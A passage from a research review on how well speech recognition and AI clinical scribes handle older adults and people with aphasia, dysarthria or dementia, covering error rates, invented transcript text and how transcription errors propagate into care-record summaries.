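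Accent probably explains part of the gap in the Netherlands. Among older Dutch speakers, every system's error rate differed significantly by region and was highest for people from the southern edge of the country. Regional differences were small among Dutch teenagers and among Flemish speakers. The Jasmin recordings date from 2006, so the over-65s were born around 1940 or earlier, and the teenagers are now in their thirties. Some of the apparent effect of age may be a difference between two generations' accents, and people turning 70 today may not have the older group's accents.

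The evidence against a large age gap includes a small test in a clinical setting. In *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?*, van Dijk, Kuiper and colleagues (2025) tested Whisper large-v3 on recordings of ten people aged 65 or over, from the volunteer panel of a geriatric clinic in Leiden, talking to a chatbot about quality of life and frailty. Its WER was 6% ignoring fillers, capitals and punctuation, and 12% counting them. A version of Whisper that other researchers had fine-tuned on older Dutch speakers did worse, at 14% on the first measure. Van Dijk and colleagues also tested Whisper large-v3 on 200 clips of people aged 60 or over reading aloud, from Common Voice, a public collection of volunteers' recordings. Its WER was 4%, the same as the published figure for the whole Dutch part of the collection.

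The Common Voice comparison is useful, but the 6% needs caution because it rests on 11 minutes of speech. The researchers also made the reference transcripts by correcting Whisper large-v3's own output, which gives that model an advantage because a person checking a plausible sentence can easily miss a wrong word. A low average also doesn't rule out serious mistakes by closely related models. In a conversation meant to assess frailty, Whisper large-v3-turbo, a smaller and faster version, made the very serious error of transcribing one participant's "too complicated again" as "yes, it is very good" (both in Dutch).

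These studies conflict less than they appear to. Good systems seem to do about as well on healthy older volunteers reading aloud as on other adults, and the clearest gap appears in a group with strong regional accents. The ageing voice may still have a modest effect, but these results don't suggest that being over 65 is enough to make a transcript unusable.

Impairment had a much larger effect in the Dutch study. Zhang and colleagues also tested the systems on a 35-year-old man with severe dysarthria, and even the best system for him, Whisper large-v3, had a WER above 75%. Google's Chirp 2, which had the lowest error rates on the other speakers overall, had the highest error rate on him. Someone choosing a product by its results on older adults in general could therefore pick the worst one for an older adult with severe dysarthria.

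Buyers can't assume that an update will help. Microsoft's Dutch system did worse in July 2025 than in June 2024 in 19 of 20 comparisons, while the differences between age groups hardly changed. Whisper large-v2's WER fell by about 12 points on average when it transcribed long recordings instead of single utterances, so the absolute error rates in a test like this may not carry over to a scribe that records a whole consultation.

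### Dementia and mild cognitive impairment

Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, analysed recordings of 83 older Americans reading scripted commands to Amazon's Alexa, such as "Alexa, what time is it?" The recordings came from the Alexa app, but the researchers transcribed them with the small and medium versions of Whisper, which can run on a laptop. The results therefore don't show how well Amazon's software understood these speakers.

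| Group | Speakers | Mean age | Average WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitively normal | 30 | 71 | about 12% |
| Mild cognitive impairment | 28 | 72 | about 14% |
| Dementia | 25 | 78 | 32% |

The people with dementia were about seven years older than the cognitively normal group, so the researchers included age in a regression, along with gender, race, education and experience with voice assistants. Dementia still added 14 points to WER, and age had no significant effect. This is good evidence that age alone does not explain the gap in the table. The study provides little evidence about how WER differs between 75-year-olds and 40-year-olds, because all the participants were older adults.

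The small difference between the cognitively normal and mildly impaired groups was not significant. Cohn and colleagues sorted these people by scores on a short screening test rather than by clinical diagnosis, which may have made the groups less distinct. Reading from a script may also have hidden problems such as searching for words. An earlier analysis they cite did find a difference on read commands, with a WER of 27% for people with mild impairment and 22% for people without.

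The gap for dementia also depended on the type of command. It was largest for commands that control devices in the home, such as turning on a light, and close to zero for setting reminders. Smart-home products for people with dementia rely heavily on device-control commands.

Three acoustic features were associated with more errors: lower volume, greater shimmer (irregular variation in loudness from one vocal fold vibration to the next), and a smaller share of silence in the recording. The link with less silence is surprising because dementia usually brings more pauses, and long silences raised error rates in the aphasia audit. The speakers with dementia paused less in these recordings, possibly because they didn't leave the usual gap after "Alexa". If so, the finding may apply only to voice assistants. A typical difference between speakers (one standard deviation) in any of the three features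 changed WER by only one or two points, so these features probably account for a minor part of the gap.

A current product would probably have a WER below 32% on the same commands. The gap for dementia was significantly smaller with the medium model than with the small one, and both are much less accurate than the larger versions of Whisper. In the Leiden recordings, Whisper small had a WER of 17%, medium 11% and large-v3 6%. But people in a consultation don't read from a script, and Cohn and colleagues expect the gap to be wider in spontaneous speech. Nobody can tell from this study whether the more accurate model or the unscripted speech would matter more.

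### What human listeners add

A high error rate can mean that the software is poor or that the speech is hard for anyone to understand. Asking people to transcribe the same clips helps to distinguish these causes. Suppose a system gets 20% of an older woman's words wrong. If listeners get only 3% wrong, the software is missing words that people can make out, and better training data might fix the problem. If listeners also get 20% wrong, a better microphone or asking her to repeat the sentence may help more than a new model.

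In *Benchmarking Human and Automatic Speech Recognition of Diverse Speech*, Huisman, Popa and colleagues (2026) compared ASR systems with Dutch listeners on clips of children, older adults and Flemish speakers. The systems performed about as well as the listeners and in some cases better, with Google's Telephony system ahead of the others. The results are preliminary. When the researchers compared the systems' error rates on these clips with those on the full Jasmin test sets, they found that the choice of clips influenced the conclusion.

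*Human vs AI*, a student poster by Weng, compared listeners' transcriptions of 40 clips of Dutch speakers aged 65 or over with those of Google Telephony and a research model. Error rates were comparable and correlated, which suggests that some of the same speakers are hard for both people and machines to transcribe. The listeners did significantly worse on some regions and ages than on others, while the ASR systems showed no significant differences. This is probably because there were so few clips, since Zhang and colleagues tested the same Google system on the full collection and found clear regional differences among older Dutch speakers.

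If these findings hold up, most of the remaining errors on healthy older speakers are ones a stranger might also make. But a stranger listening through headphones is a low standard for a consultation, because a doctor or social worker can see the speaker's face, knows what the conversation is about and can ask again. Familiarity with the speaker also helps, as it does for Paulo Condado's family and close colleagues. A comparison with strangers could therefore make a system look adequate when it is much worse at recognizing the speaker's words than the person it is taking notes for. Listeners can also say when they didn't catch a word, but a plain transcript often doesn't show which words were unclear.

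Speech recognizers still haven't been compared with ordinary listeners on speech from people with dementia. The human annotators in the Alexa study could transcribe the commands, so the speech can't have been completely unintelligible. But the commands came from a fixed list, which made them easy to guess, and Cohn and colleagues didn't measure how many words an ordinary listener would have missed.

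### Who is missing from the tests

These studies use low age cut-offs of 50, 60 or 65, which put people who still work in the same group as people of 95, and most collections contain many more of the former. Recruitment also favours healthy, confident people. Tu and colleagues' older speakers appear in YouTube videos, Common Voice depends on people who volunteer to record themselves online, and the Leiden participants belonged to a research panel. Van Dijk and colleagues asked the Leiden participants to play the part of someone their own age, so they weren't talking about their own health.

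People with more severe problems often drop out of the data later, when researchers prepare it. Cohn and colleagues excluded four people with severe cognitive impairment who had struggled to read the sentences aloud. Two participants with dementia produced only a few usable commands because they had difficulty saying "Alexa", the word that starts the recording. Researchers can't calculate a word error rate for someone who can't start a recording, even though the product doesn't work for that person at all.

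Unclear speech is hard to include in any test because calculating WER requires a reference transcript. Tu and colleagues removed segments that annotators found unintelligible and audio too unclear for a stable evaluation. An AI scribe, however, has to produce something from such speech or leave it out without anyone noticing. Nearly all these exclusions remove people who would probably have had high error rates, so the published rates for older adults are likely to be too low for the population that uses health and social care most.

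*The development of an automatic speech recognition model using interview data* describes a model for research interviews in long-term care for older adults. Its initial word error rate was 48.3%, which the researchers attribute to background noise and mispronunciations. Fine-tuning on interview recordings reduced the average to 24.3%. In a later test, residents had the highest error rate of the people interviewed, but at 22.7% it was only slightly above the median of 22.1%. This suggests the setting may matter more than the residents' voices, although it's also possible that the residents who could manage a research interview were the ones who spoke most clearly.

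## Text that nobody spoke

Most errors in the previous sections are words that a system got wrong or left out. ASR systems also sometimes add text that corresponds to nothing in the recording, which researchers usually call hallucination. Mei and colleagues quote an AphasiaBank speaker who "became ill with a fairly serious strain of viral something". Whisper transcribed those words correctly and then added "but I didn't take any medication, I took Hyperactivated Antibiotics". A doctor reading the transcript would see a treatment history that the speaker never gave.

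### What counts as invented text

*HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful definition. Annotators listened to clips from company earnings calls and marked any text that had "no phonetic correspondence" with the sound. By this rule, "this guy" in place of "the sky" is a misheard word, because the two sound alike. Wrong inferences by the summariser are a separate problem, and better speech recognition won't stop a language model from adding a diagnosis that nobody mentioned to the summary of a correct transcript.

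A transcript that keeps the repetitions of someone who stutters is accurate. But when someone says a phrase once and the transcript repeats it 20 times, the model is stuck in a loop. The HALAS annotators counted a loop as a hallucination only if nobody had said the phrase. Other studies count every loop, which can raise their totals considerably.

Text in the wrong language can be either a mishearing or an invention. GPT-4o transcribed "Usually minus several buttons" as the Welsh-looking "Lygau mae sawl bacyns", which roughly follows the sounds of the English and so is an extreme mishearing. Mei and colleagues counted foreign text as invented only when they listened to the recording and found that the text didn't resemble the sounds of the spoken words.

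Sentences that the software completes are harder to judge. Someone with aphasia might say "I went to the" and stop, and the transcript might add "hospital". The added word should count as invented even though it may be what they meant, because the transcript presents a guess as the speaker's own words. A relative might have made the same guess aloud, but the speaker could have shaken their head to reject it.

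Newer systems can also insert keywords that developers supply. OpenAI's *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe* (2026) explains how developers can list keywords, such as medication names, that a recording may contain, and advises them to check that the transcript doesn't include keywords nobody said. If a listed drug appears where the speaker paused, the system has invented it rather than misheard a similar-sounding name.

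The definition works least well for the least intelligible speakers, because a listener who can't make out what someone said can't tell whether the transcript corresponds to it. The HALAS arbitrator marked 14% of examples as inaudible, and Mei and colleagues removed recordings containing unintelligible words, so each study provides little evidence about invented text in very unclear speech.

### How a pause can become a sentence

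At each step, a decoder like Whisper's either writes another piece of text or produces a marker that ends the transcript. During speech, the sound usually determines which. During a long pause, the encoder passes on little information, so the choice depends mostly on the text so far and on patterns from training. The model usually stops, but if it writes a word instead, that word becomes context for the next step, and a sentence that has just begun seldom ends after one word. If, hypothetically, the model had a 95% chance of stopping at a pause but only a 20% chance after the first wrong word, most pauses would produce no text and a few would produce a whole fluent sentence.

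The wording of invented text often reveals its source, which is the captions of online videos. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 sound files without speech, and it wrote text for 40.3% of them (*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*). "Thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up about 35% of these outputs. Another common output credited a group of volunteer subtitlers. Video captions contain such phrases, often over closing music or silence.

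Some direct evidence suggests that the model makes little use of the sound when it invents words. In *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured the attention weights of a recogniser built on a small language model. These weights determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next word. For ordinary words the weights shifted between sound and text, but for invented words they stayed almost entirely on the text.

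Yan and colleagues also found that a larger language model lowered their improved recogniser's WER from 6.6% to 4.7% but raised their hallucination measure from 8.7% to 12.8%. The rise is more informative than the exact figures, because the researchers define hallucinated words as a kind of insertion, yet the smaller model's 8.7% is far above its insertion rate of 0.7%. The test also used audiobooks, not impaired speech.

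If pauses trigger text that nobody spoke, these errors will mainly affect people who pause often while speaking, such as people with aphasia and people who stutter.

### The first count in aphasic speech

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's Whisper service for text that nobody spoke, using interviews with 437 people from AphasiaBank. They cut the interviews into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each, 5,335 from speakers with aphasia and 7,805 from controls, and ran them through Whisper in April and May 2023.

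The researchers transcribed the same audio twice because invented text tends to change from one run to the next. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The first transcript added text about a mixing bowl of softened butter, and the second added text about sticks dipped in egg wash. The researchers hand-checked segments where the two runs differed by several words and the transcript was longer than the reference. They confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%, which their abstract rounds to "roughly 1%". This method misses invented text that was the same in both runs.

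The 187 segments produced 312 transcripts with invented text, and the researchers judged 38% of these harmful. The invented text involved violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes in 19% of the 312 transcripts. It made up names, relationships or health conditions in 13%, and imitated a video presenter or pointed to a website in 8% (some transcripts fell into more than one category). When a speaker gave an uncertain account of a boy and an umbrella, Whisper added that he "killed a number of people". The researchers judged harm from the content of the text and did not study what happened to anyone as a result.

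Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from controls. The gap was statistically significant and remained after the researchers matched the groups on age, education and other characteristics. On average, speakers with aphasia were not speaking for 41% of a segment, compared with 15% for controls.

Pauses probably explain only part of the gap between speakers with and without aphasia. Within the aphasia group, segments with invented text were only slightly more non-vocal on average than the others (42.4% versus 40.6%). In the researchers' regression, a rise in non-vocal time from 15% to 41% increases the odds of invented text by about 28%. At the same share of non-vocal time, aphasia increases the odds by about 44%, though that estimate is not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

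By December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, it still invented text for only 12 of the 187 segments, nine of them from speakers with aphasia. Koenecke and colleagues also ran the 187 segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI, found nothing comparable, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. This was a weak test because they had chosen segments where Whisper failed, and another system might invent text in different ones.

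### The later aphasia audit

In their audit, Mei and colleagues looked for invented text in October 2023 transcripts of 6,185 longer recordings. They hand-checked 1,198 files selected for extreme scores on measures such as character error rate and confirmed 56 cases, all from Whisper.

| | Speakers with aphasia | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 4,342 | 1,843 |
| Confirmed cases | 53 | 3 |
| Minimum rate | 1.2% | 0.16% |

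These are lower bounds because nobody checked the other 4,987 files by hand. Those files may well contain invented text too, since a short invention in a long, otherwise accurate transcript hardly changes the scores used to select files for checking. Even at the minimum rate of 1.2% per turn, a conversation with 20 turns has about a one in five chance of containing invented text, assuming the turns are independent.

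The table suggests that the rate was at least seven times higher for speakers with aphasia, but that ratio is less certain than the two minimum rates. Transcripts of aphasic speech scored worse, so more of them probably reached the reviewers, who then had more chances to find invented text. The mix of cases also differs from that in *Careless Whisper*, because 35 of the 56 files contained text in other languages, which Koenecke and colleagues did not count. Spot checks found no cases from the other five services, but they can't establish that those services never invent text.

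The audit also tested whether pauses explain the invented text. In its regression, the odds of invented text were about 2.3 times as high for a recording that was half silent as for one that was a tenth silent. At the same level of silence, the odds were about 4.5 times as high for speakers with aphasia as for those without, though the selection of files may have inflated this figure. In February 2024 the researchers altered 241 recordings to see what would trigger invented text. Adding ten seconds of silence at the start had no significant effect, but adding loud noise throughout and cutting the recording off mid-sentence both did.

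A better explanation is therefore that models invent text when the audio gives them weak or incomplete evidence. A pause can cause this, and so could software that decides too early that someone has finished speaking, because it gives the model only part of a sentence.

### Why word error rate barely registers it

Suppose a consultation contains 1,500 words, and the ASR system adds "I stopped taking the blood pressure tablets because they made me dizzy". The sentence has 12 words, all insertions, so it adds

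12 / 1,500 = 0.008

to the word error rate, or 0.8 percentage points. A transcript with a WER of 8% now has 8.8%. Leaving out "the" 12 times would have the same effect. If one consultation in 100 contains such a sentence, the average WER over all of them rises by only 0.008 points, far too little to affect a comparison between products.

In HALAS, invented text appeared in transcripts with a WER as low as 6.25%. Given one transcript with invented text and one without, the best scores that Barański and colleagues tested ranked the one with invented text as worse about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These scores require a reference transcript. The best detector that worked without one used internal signals from Whisper large-v3. It caught 58.5% of the transcripts with invented text, but 46% of the transcripts it flagged had none.

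Many invented phrases are also too short to look suspicious. "Okay", "thank you" and "yes" were among the most common in HALAS. If a doctor asks "Are you still taking the tablets?" and the patient is silent, an invented "yes" could do more harm than an invented paragraph about a video channel.

### Filtering out silence

The simplest fix is to remove the stretches without speech before the model receives them. A small program called a voice activity detector decides which parts of a recording contain a voice. In their 2025 study, Barański and colleagues took 80 clips that Whisper had transcribed correctly, added up to 30 seconds of noise before or after the speech, and compared several methods:

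| Method | Files with detected inventions or loops | WER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 105% |
| Whisper's own silence setting | 14.6% | 40% |
| Removing loops and a list of known phrases | 0% | 17% |
| Silero voice activity detector | 0.2% | 8% |
| Silero, then removing loops and known phrases | 0% | 6.5% |

The zero counts are weak evidence that no invented text remained. The researchers detected invented text by searching for loops of repeated text and for phrases on a list, so removing those same loops and phrases was bound to bring the count to zero. The fall in word error rate (WER) is better evidence, and it shows that Silero works well on clear speech with background noise. The list also has to omit phrases like "thank you", because patients do say them.

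If a filter misclassifies the quiet, breathy voice of a person with a speech disability as background noise, it deletes their words before the ASR system can transcribe them. This test did not measure that risk. Filtering also can't stop a model from adding unspoken words while someone is talking, and the HALAS annotators had excluded clips without speech.

### Retraining and other designs

Developers can also train a model to write nothing when nobody speaks. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) ran Whisper large-v3 without its usual safeguards on 42 clips of background hiss, and it wrote words for 26 of them. The best retrained version wrote words for only one, but on real recordings without speech it still did so for 48%, down from almost 100%.

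Training on silence alone can make a model miss real speech. One Malaysian version of Whisper wrote words for only 17% of the silent clips, but it recovered 41% of short spoken phrases, compared with 70% for the original. It also returned nothing for 58% of clips in which a sound or phrase was repeated, which is worrying for people who stutter. Zolkepli's better version was also trained on synthetic recordings of the phrases that Whisper tends to invent, so it had examples of when to write them and when not to. It recovered 83% of spoken phrases, but its error rate across 58 languages rose.

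Another approach adjusts the model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) cut the rate at which Whisper large-v3 invents text for non-speech audio from 87% to 27%, with a small loss of accuracy on speech.

Switching to another company's model doesn't remove the problem. All seven models in HALAS, including three from Nvidia, invented text, in 21% to 44% of clips. The researchers chose clips on which the models disagreed, so everyday rates will be much lower. Nvidia's Parakeet, which has a different design from Whisper, invented text in 34% of the clips. Ten stock phrases accounted for 83% of its inventions, but GPT-4o mini rated more than a quarter of these inventions as seriously distorting the meaning.

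*The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (Sayed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) covers two further model designs, including CTC. In both, skipping the last stage of the encoder changed the output for nearly every utterance. This shows where such models could start producing text unconnected to the audio, but not how often that happens in use.

### Current systems

Speech recognition systems in use in 2026 still produce invented text, although newer commercial models seem to produce much less of it. In OpenAI's own test on background noise and silence, its December 2025 transcription model produced about 90% fewer hallucinations than Whisper v2 and about 70% fewer than earlier GPT-4o transcription models (Salama, 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice*). OpenAI gives no absolute rate. It also gives no results for separate groups of speakers, so the test doesn't show whether people with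 aphasia benefited as much as everyone else.

General-purpose models that accept sound can fail in the same way. In an example from *HalluAudio* (2026), testers gave models white noise and asked what the speaker was saying. GPT-4o-Audio-Preview described a crisis in higher education, and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "She asked if I had seen the movie." Because the question implied that there was a speaker, this is a harder test than plain transcription.

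OpenAI's *Speech to text* says the company released a successor to its Whisper service in July 2026 and will shut down the old one on 26 February 2027. Anyone can keep running the downloadable versions after that. Zolkepli put downloads of Whisper large-v3 at about 4.6 million a month in September 2026, roughly eight times as many as the next most downloaded open model in the comparison.

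## How transcript errors reach summaries and care records

People who later read a care record see the AI scribe's summary but rarely the transcript behind it. The harm from a transcript error therefore depends on how the language model that writes the summary handles it. The model may leave the error out, correct it from context, repeat it, or add claims based on it.

### What happens to an error

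A note is much shorter than the conversation it describes, so it leaves out many transcript errors along with the small talk around them. But it can also leave out important information that the transcript garbled. If a patient with slurred speech mentions chest pain on the stairs and the transcript contains a string of unrelated words, the summariser has no symptom to list, and a later reader may assume that the patient had no chest pain. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, tested seven scribes on eight recorded consultations and found that omissions were the most common error. BMJ Future Health's *Impact of acoustic and informational noise on AI-generated clinical summaries* (2025) reports that a scribe made notably more errors, especially omissions, when testers added acoustic noise.

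A transcript error can be repaired when the rest of the sentence reveals it. *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records* quotes a dictated dental record that was transcribed as "the upper left K9 is measly angulated". A model with dental vocabulary could restore "canine" and "mesially", which means toward the midline of the dental arch.

A lost negation usually leaves no such clue, so the error carries over into the note. *Beyond WER* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient who described some red, tender skin and added "I don't see that larger circular rash". With background noise, the transcript lost "don't", and the note recorded a rash the patient had denied. A physician interviewed for *Can the Administrative Loads of Physicians be Alleviated by AI-Facilitated Clinical Documentation?* reported often seeing the same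 kind of reversal in real use.

*Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* gives a rough idea of how often wrong content reaches clinical notes. The researchers scripted interpreters' mistakes into simulated consultations, and more than half of the mistakes appeared in the notes of two commercial scribes. Mistakes in conveying the patient's words reached the notes more often than mistakes in conveying the clinician's. The recordings presumably also contained what each person had originally said, so the scribes could have detected the conflict, whereas a summariser working from a faulty transcript has no original speech to compare it with.

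In another example from Jiang and colleagues, a patient could climb "3 or 4 flights of stairs" before getting breathless, but the transcript had "three or four steps". Working from this error, the summariser produced a note that recorded near-total exercise intolerance instead of a mild limitation. This can change how urgent the case looks and what the scribe recommends.

Gaps in the transcript can have the same effect. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations, mostly acted or written for testing, through three commercial scribes. In one consultation, a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to a question about allergies, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy. Aspirin is a standard emergency treatment for a suspected heart attack, so staff who believed the note might withhold it. Another patient's name was inaudible, and the note called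 them "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. Transcripts of less intelligible speakers have more of these gaps.

Even correctly transcribed words can mislead if the software attributes them to the wrong person. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* describes how a clinician's question can reappear as the patient's statement. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians recall a draft that recorded a spouse's transplant status as the patient's.

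Summarisers also make mistakes when the transcript is right. One of the three products that Fox and colleagues tested received written transcripts instead of audio, so its input had no recognition errors. At least one failure survived a strict check in 21% of its notes, compared with 40% and 42% for the two products that received audio. The difference may not be due to speech recognition, because the products also differ in other ways. To isolate the effect of the transcript, a test has to keep the summariser the same and change only its input.

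### Good summaries from bad transcripts

The strongest evidence that summaries can be good despite poor transcription comes from office meetings. In *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition*, Cornell, Boeddeker and colleagues (2025) review CHiME-7 and CHiME-8, two competitions in transcribing conversations recorded with distant microphones. They gave Gemini 2.0 Flash each competing system's transcripts of one set of meetings, which averaged six minutes and about 1,600 words. Gemini wrote summaries of about 200 words, which had to include who said what. GPT-4o then scored the summaries from 1 to 5 on qualities such as coherence, relevance and factual consistency with the correct transcript.

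The speech recognition systems' error rates ranged from about 11% to about 70%, but most differences between their summary scores were too small to be meaningful. Transcripts with about half the words right produced summaries about as good as those from transcripts with about 80% right. People in a meeting return to the same subject many times, so a summary based on the remaining correct words can still include the main points.

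The competition's version of WER, which produced the 70% figure, also counts a correct word as an error if the transcript assigns it to the wrong speaker, and it counts that word twice, once as missing and once as inserted. A transcript can therefore have a very high error rate while containing most of what people said. When Cornell and colleagues deleted half the words at random from a correct transcript, the summaries became noticeably worse, although the error rate was only about 50%. A transcript of severely dysarthric speech is closer to this deletion test, because the words are wrong or missing.

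The summaries' factual consistency also declined more with transcription errors than the overall results suggest. Across 1,760 combinations of system and meeting, the correlation between consistency scores and error rate was −0.54, so differences in error rate account for a little under a third of the variation in those scores. Cornell and colleagues conclude that summaries are a poor way to test transcription for any use that depends on the exact words.

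There is some evidence that language models can correct transcript errors in medicine. *Accents Still Confuse AI* tested Whisper and a related system, WhisperX, on clinical texts spoken by native and non-native speakers of English. Both systems made significantly more errors on the non-native speakers, and passing the transcripts through GPT-4o recovered the lost accuracy. Clinical texts are a favourable case for this kind of correction because they contain conventional phrases and technical terms that a language model can recognise even when they are slightly mistranscribed.

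Shapira, Chazan and Cohen (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks*, looked for the point at which errors begin to matter. They added increasing amounts of office noise to synthetic speech, transcribed it with a small version of Whisper, and gave the transcripts to four language models. The models tolerated some error, and the amount differed by task and model. Shapira and colleagues define the limit as the lowest WER at which scores fall significantly below those for a perfect transcript, so a larger test would probably find a lower limit.

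The researchers also corrected one type of word at a time and found that correcting names of people, places and the like usually made the most difference to the summaries. GPT-4o mini wrote the best summaries when the transcripts were fairly clean but fell behind the other models as errors increased. A developer who tests summarisers only on clear speech could therefore choose the wrong one for people whose transcripts are poor.

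### Small errors and unsafe notes

The noise test by Jiang and colleagues suggests the opposite. They added background noise to recordings of 272 simulated consultations of the kind that medical schools use in examinations. Whisper large-v3 transcribed the clean and noisy versions, and a Qwen language model turned each transcript into a structured note, using the same instructions and settings. GPT-5.2 scored each note from 1 to 5 against a list of facts that doctors had checked. The researchers counted scores of 1 and 2 as unsafe. A score of 2 means the note has at least one major error that could plausibly increase risk, such as a missing warning sign or a wrong number.

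| Recording | WER | Mean score | Unsafe notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 16.54% | 4.62 | 13.6% |
| Mild steady noise | 17.25% | 4.45 | 27.2% |
| Moderate steady noise | 18.02% | 4.43 | 25.7% |
| Strong steady noise | 20.63% | 4.23 | 40.4% |

Mild noise from offices, cafeterias and traffic raised the word error rate (WER) by only 0.71 percentage points, but the number of unsafe notes doubled from 37 to 74. Background conversation was far more harmful, and at its loudest level, WER was 55% and 92% of notes were unsafe.

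The 0.71-point rise in WER probably understates how much the transcripts changed. Noise can make some words wrong and others right, and WER measures only the net change. If 30 words go wrong and 20 others are corrected, the transcript has ten more errors but differs in 50 places. The mild-noise results hint at such hidden changes, because the notes' claims had about 273 new errors for every 100 additional word errors, and one wrong word is unlikely to cause nearly three wrong claims on average. Lost negations don't explain the doubling either, as the share of transcripts with a negation error rose only from 19% to 20% in mild noise.

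The absolute rates also depend on the judge. Jiang and colleagues had doctors check the list of facts but report no human check of GPT-5.2's scores. Fox and colleagues found failures in 28% to 97% of the same sample of notes, depending on the standard they applied. The doubling is more reliable than either rate alone because the same judge scored both sets of notes, but it may not be exact, since moderate noise produced slightly fewer unsafe notes than mild noise.

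In *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025), two clinicians compared correct and ASR versions of 298 things patients had said. They rated whether each ASR version would have made no difference to their understanding of the patient's condition, a difference with minimal clinical impact, or one with significant impact. WER tracked their ratings poorly. Semantic scores did somewhat better, but none was reliable.

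The researchers' choice of examples probably makes WER look like a worse measure than it is. They left out perfect transcripts and added extra examples with error rates of 40% or more, so the average WER was 51%. In a more ordinary sample, WER would at least separate the many error-free transcripts from the rest. The clinicians were also only moderately consistent in their ratings, agreeing on 79% of the examples. Most disagreements were over whether an error had no impact or a minimal one.

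Ellis and colleagues then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to automate the clinicians' ratings. They gave the model the correct and ASR versions of a conversation and had software refine its instructions over many rounds, using the clinicians' final ratings as the correct answers. On 50 new examples, the model matched those ratings 90% of the time (confidence interval 82% to 96%). The two clinicians' first ratings matched 94% and 80% of the time, but the clinicians had an advantage because they had settled the final ratings together.

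Such a judge could help developers find dangerous errors in large test sets. It can't be used to monitor live consultations, because it needs a correct transcript for comparison. Fifty examples is also a small number for a safety tool, and several of the researchers work for Ufonia, a company that sells automated clinical phone calls.

### Topics and facts

The meeting and consultation studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Cornell and colleagues report average quality, while Jiang and colleagues emphasise the share of notes with a serious error. In the consultation test, mild noise doubled the number of unsafe notes but lowered the mean score by less than 4%, from 4.62 to 4.45, so the mean alone would have made the noise look almost harmless.

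A simple calculation shows how both can happen. Suppose that a note is safe only if ten facts are right, such as the allergies, the doses and the symptoms that the patient denied. If each fact has a probability *p* of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is

P(unsafe) = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

When *p* rises from 1.5% to 3%, the average accuracy of the facts falls only from 98.5% to 97%. But the share of unsafe notes, meaning those that contain an error that matters, nearly doubles from 14% to 26%.

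Scores based mainly on topics may not show even this small fall. In the rash example, a summary that mentions red skin and a circular rash covers the right topics even if it is wrong about whether the patient saw a rash. Scoring each fact separately would reveal the error.

Repetition probably matters as well. People in a budget meeting mention the budget many times, but a patient may give a dose, or say "no" to a question about bleeding, only once. If the transcript gets that word wrong, nothing else in the conversation may correct it. Clinicians can say the answer back, for example "so you haven't had any bleeding", which gives the transcript a second version of the fact in a voice the system is more likely to recognise. Nobody seems to have tested how much this helps, but it takes little effort and also lets the patient correct the clinician.

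The CHiME results are reassuring for records of routine office meetings. But a care record needs the right facts, and there the evidence favours Jiang and colleagues' warning, even if their exact rates don't apply to other scribes.

### Summaries of disabled and older people's speech

None of these tests deliberately included people with speech disabilities. The closest is *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries* (Draper, Leake and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of the West of England in Bristol that tested one scribe between January and September 2025. Professional actors performed four consultations in five styles, based on personality traits such as extraversion. To test accents, the researchers kept the wording of five consultations the same and changed the voices. Most voices were computer-generated and the rest were human, giving 70 consultations in all. The researchers compared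 the scribe's summaries with human-checked transcripts and counted omissions, inaccuracies and invented statements.

Most errors were omissions. Neither communication style nor accent made a significant difference to the number of errors. This is mildly encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the scribe works equally well for everyone, because each communication style appeared in only four consultations and the computer-generated accents came from voices the researchers chose to be intelligible. Hesitant speech, poor microphones and strong regional accents could produce differences that this test would miss.

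Speech impairments did make a difference, at least to the transcripts. The scribe transcribed recordings of people with cleft palate almost perfectly, and those of people with vowel disorders nearly as well. It did significantly worse on phonological impairment, in which someone regularly leaves out or swaps speech sounds, for example saying "tat" for "cat". *Clinical AI scribes face speech variability test*, a trade-press account of the study, adds that articulation disorders also caused substantial errors.

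The scribe never summarised this impaired speech. The researchers used public recordings that weren't medical conversations, so they measured only how many words the scribe recognised. The finding that its summaries were stable therefore applies only to actors and accented voices. Most of the impairments are types that speech therapists usually diagnose in childhood. The study provides no evidence about adults with dysarthria or aphasia, whose speech differs in other ways.

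No published study seems to have used recordings of people with dysarthria, aphasia or dementia to measure the accuracy of AI summaries of their conversations. The same appears to be true of older patients as a group. The study of long-term care interviews described earlier measured only word error rates. About two fifths of Ellis and colleagues' examples came from real calls to people recovering from cataract surgery, most of whom were probably older. But the clinicians rated transcripts rather than summaries, and the researchers give no results by age.

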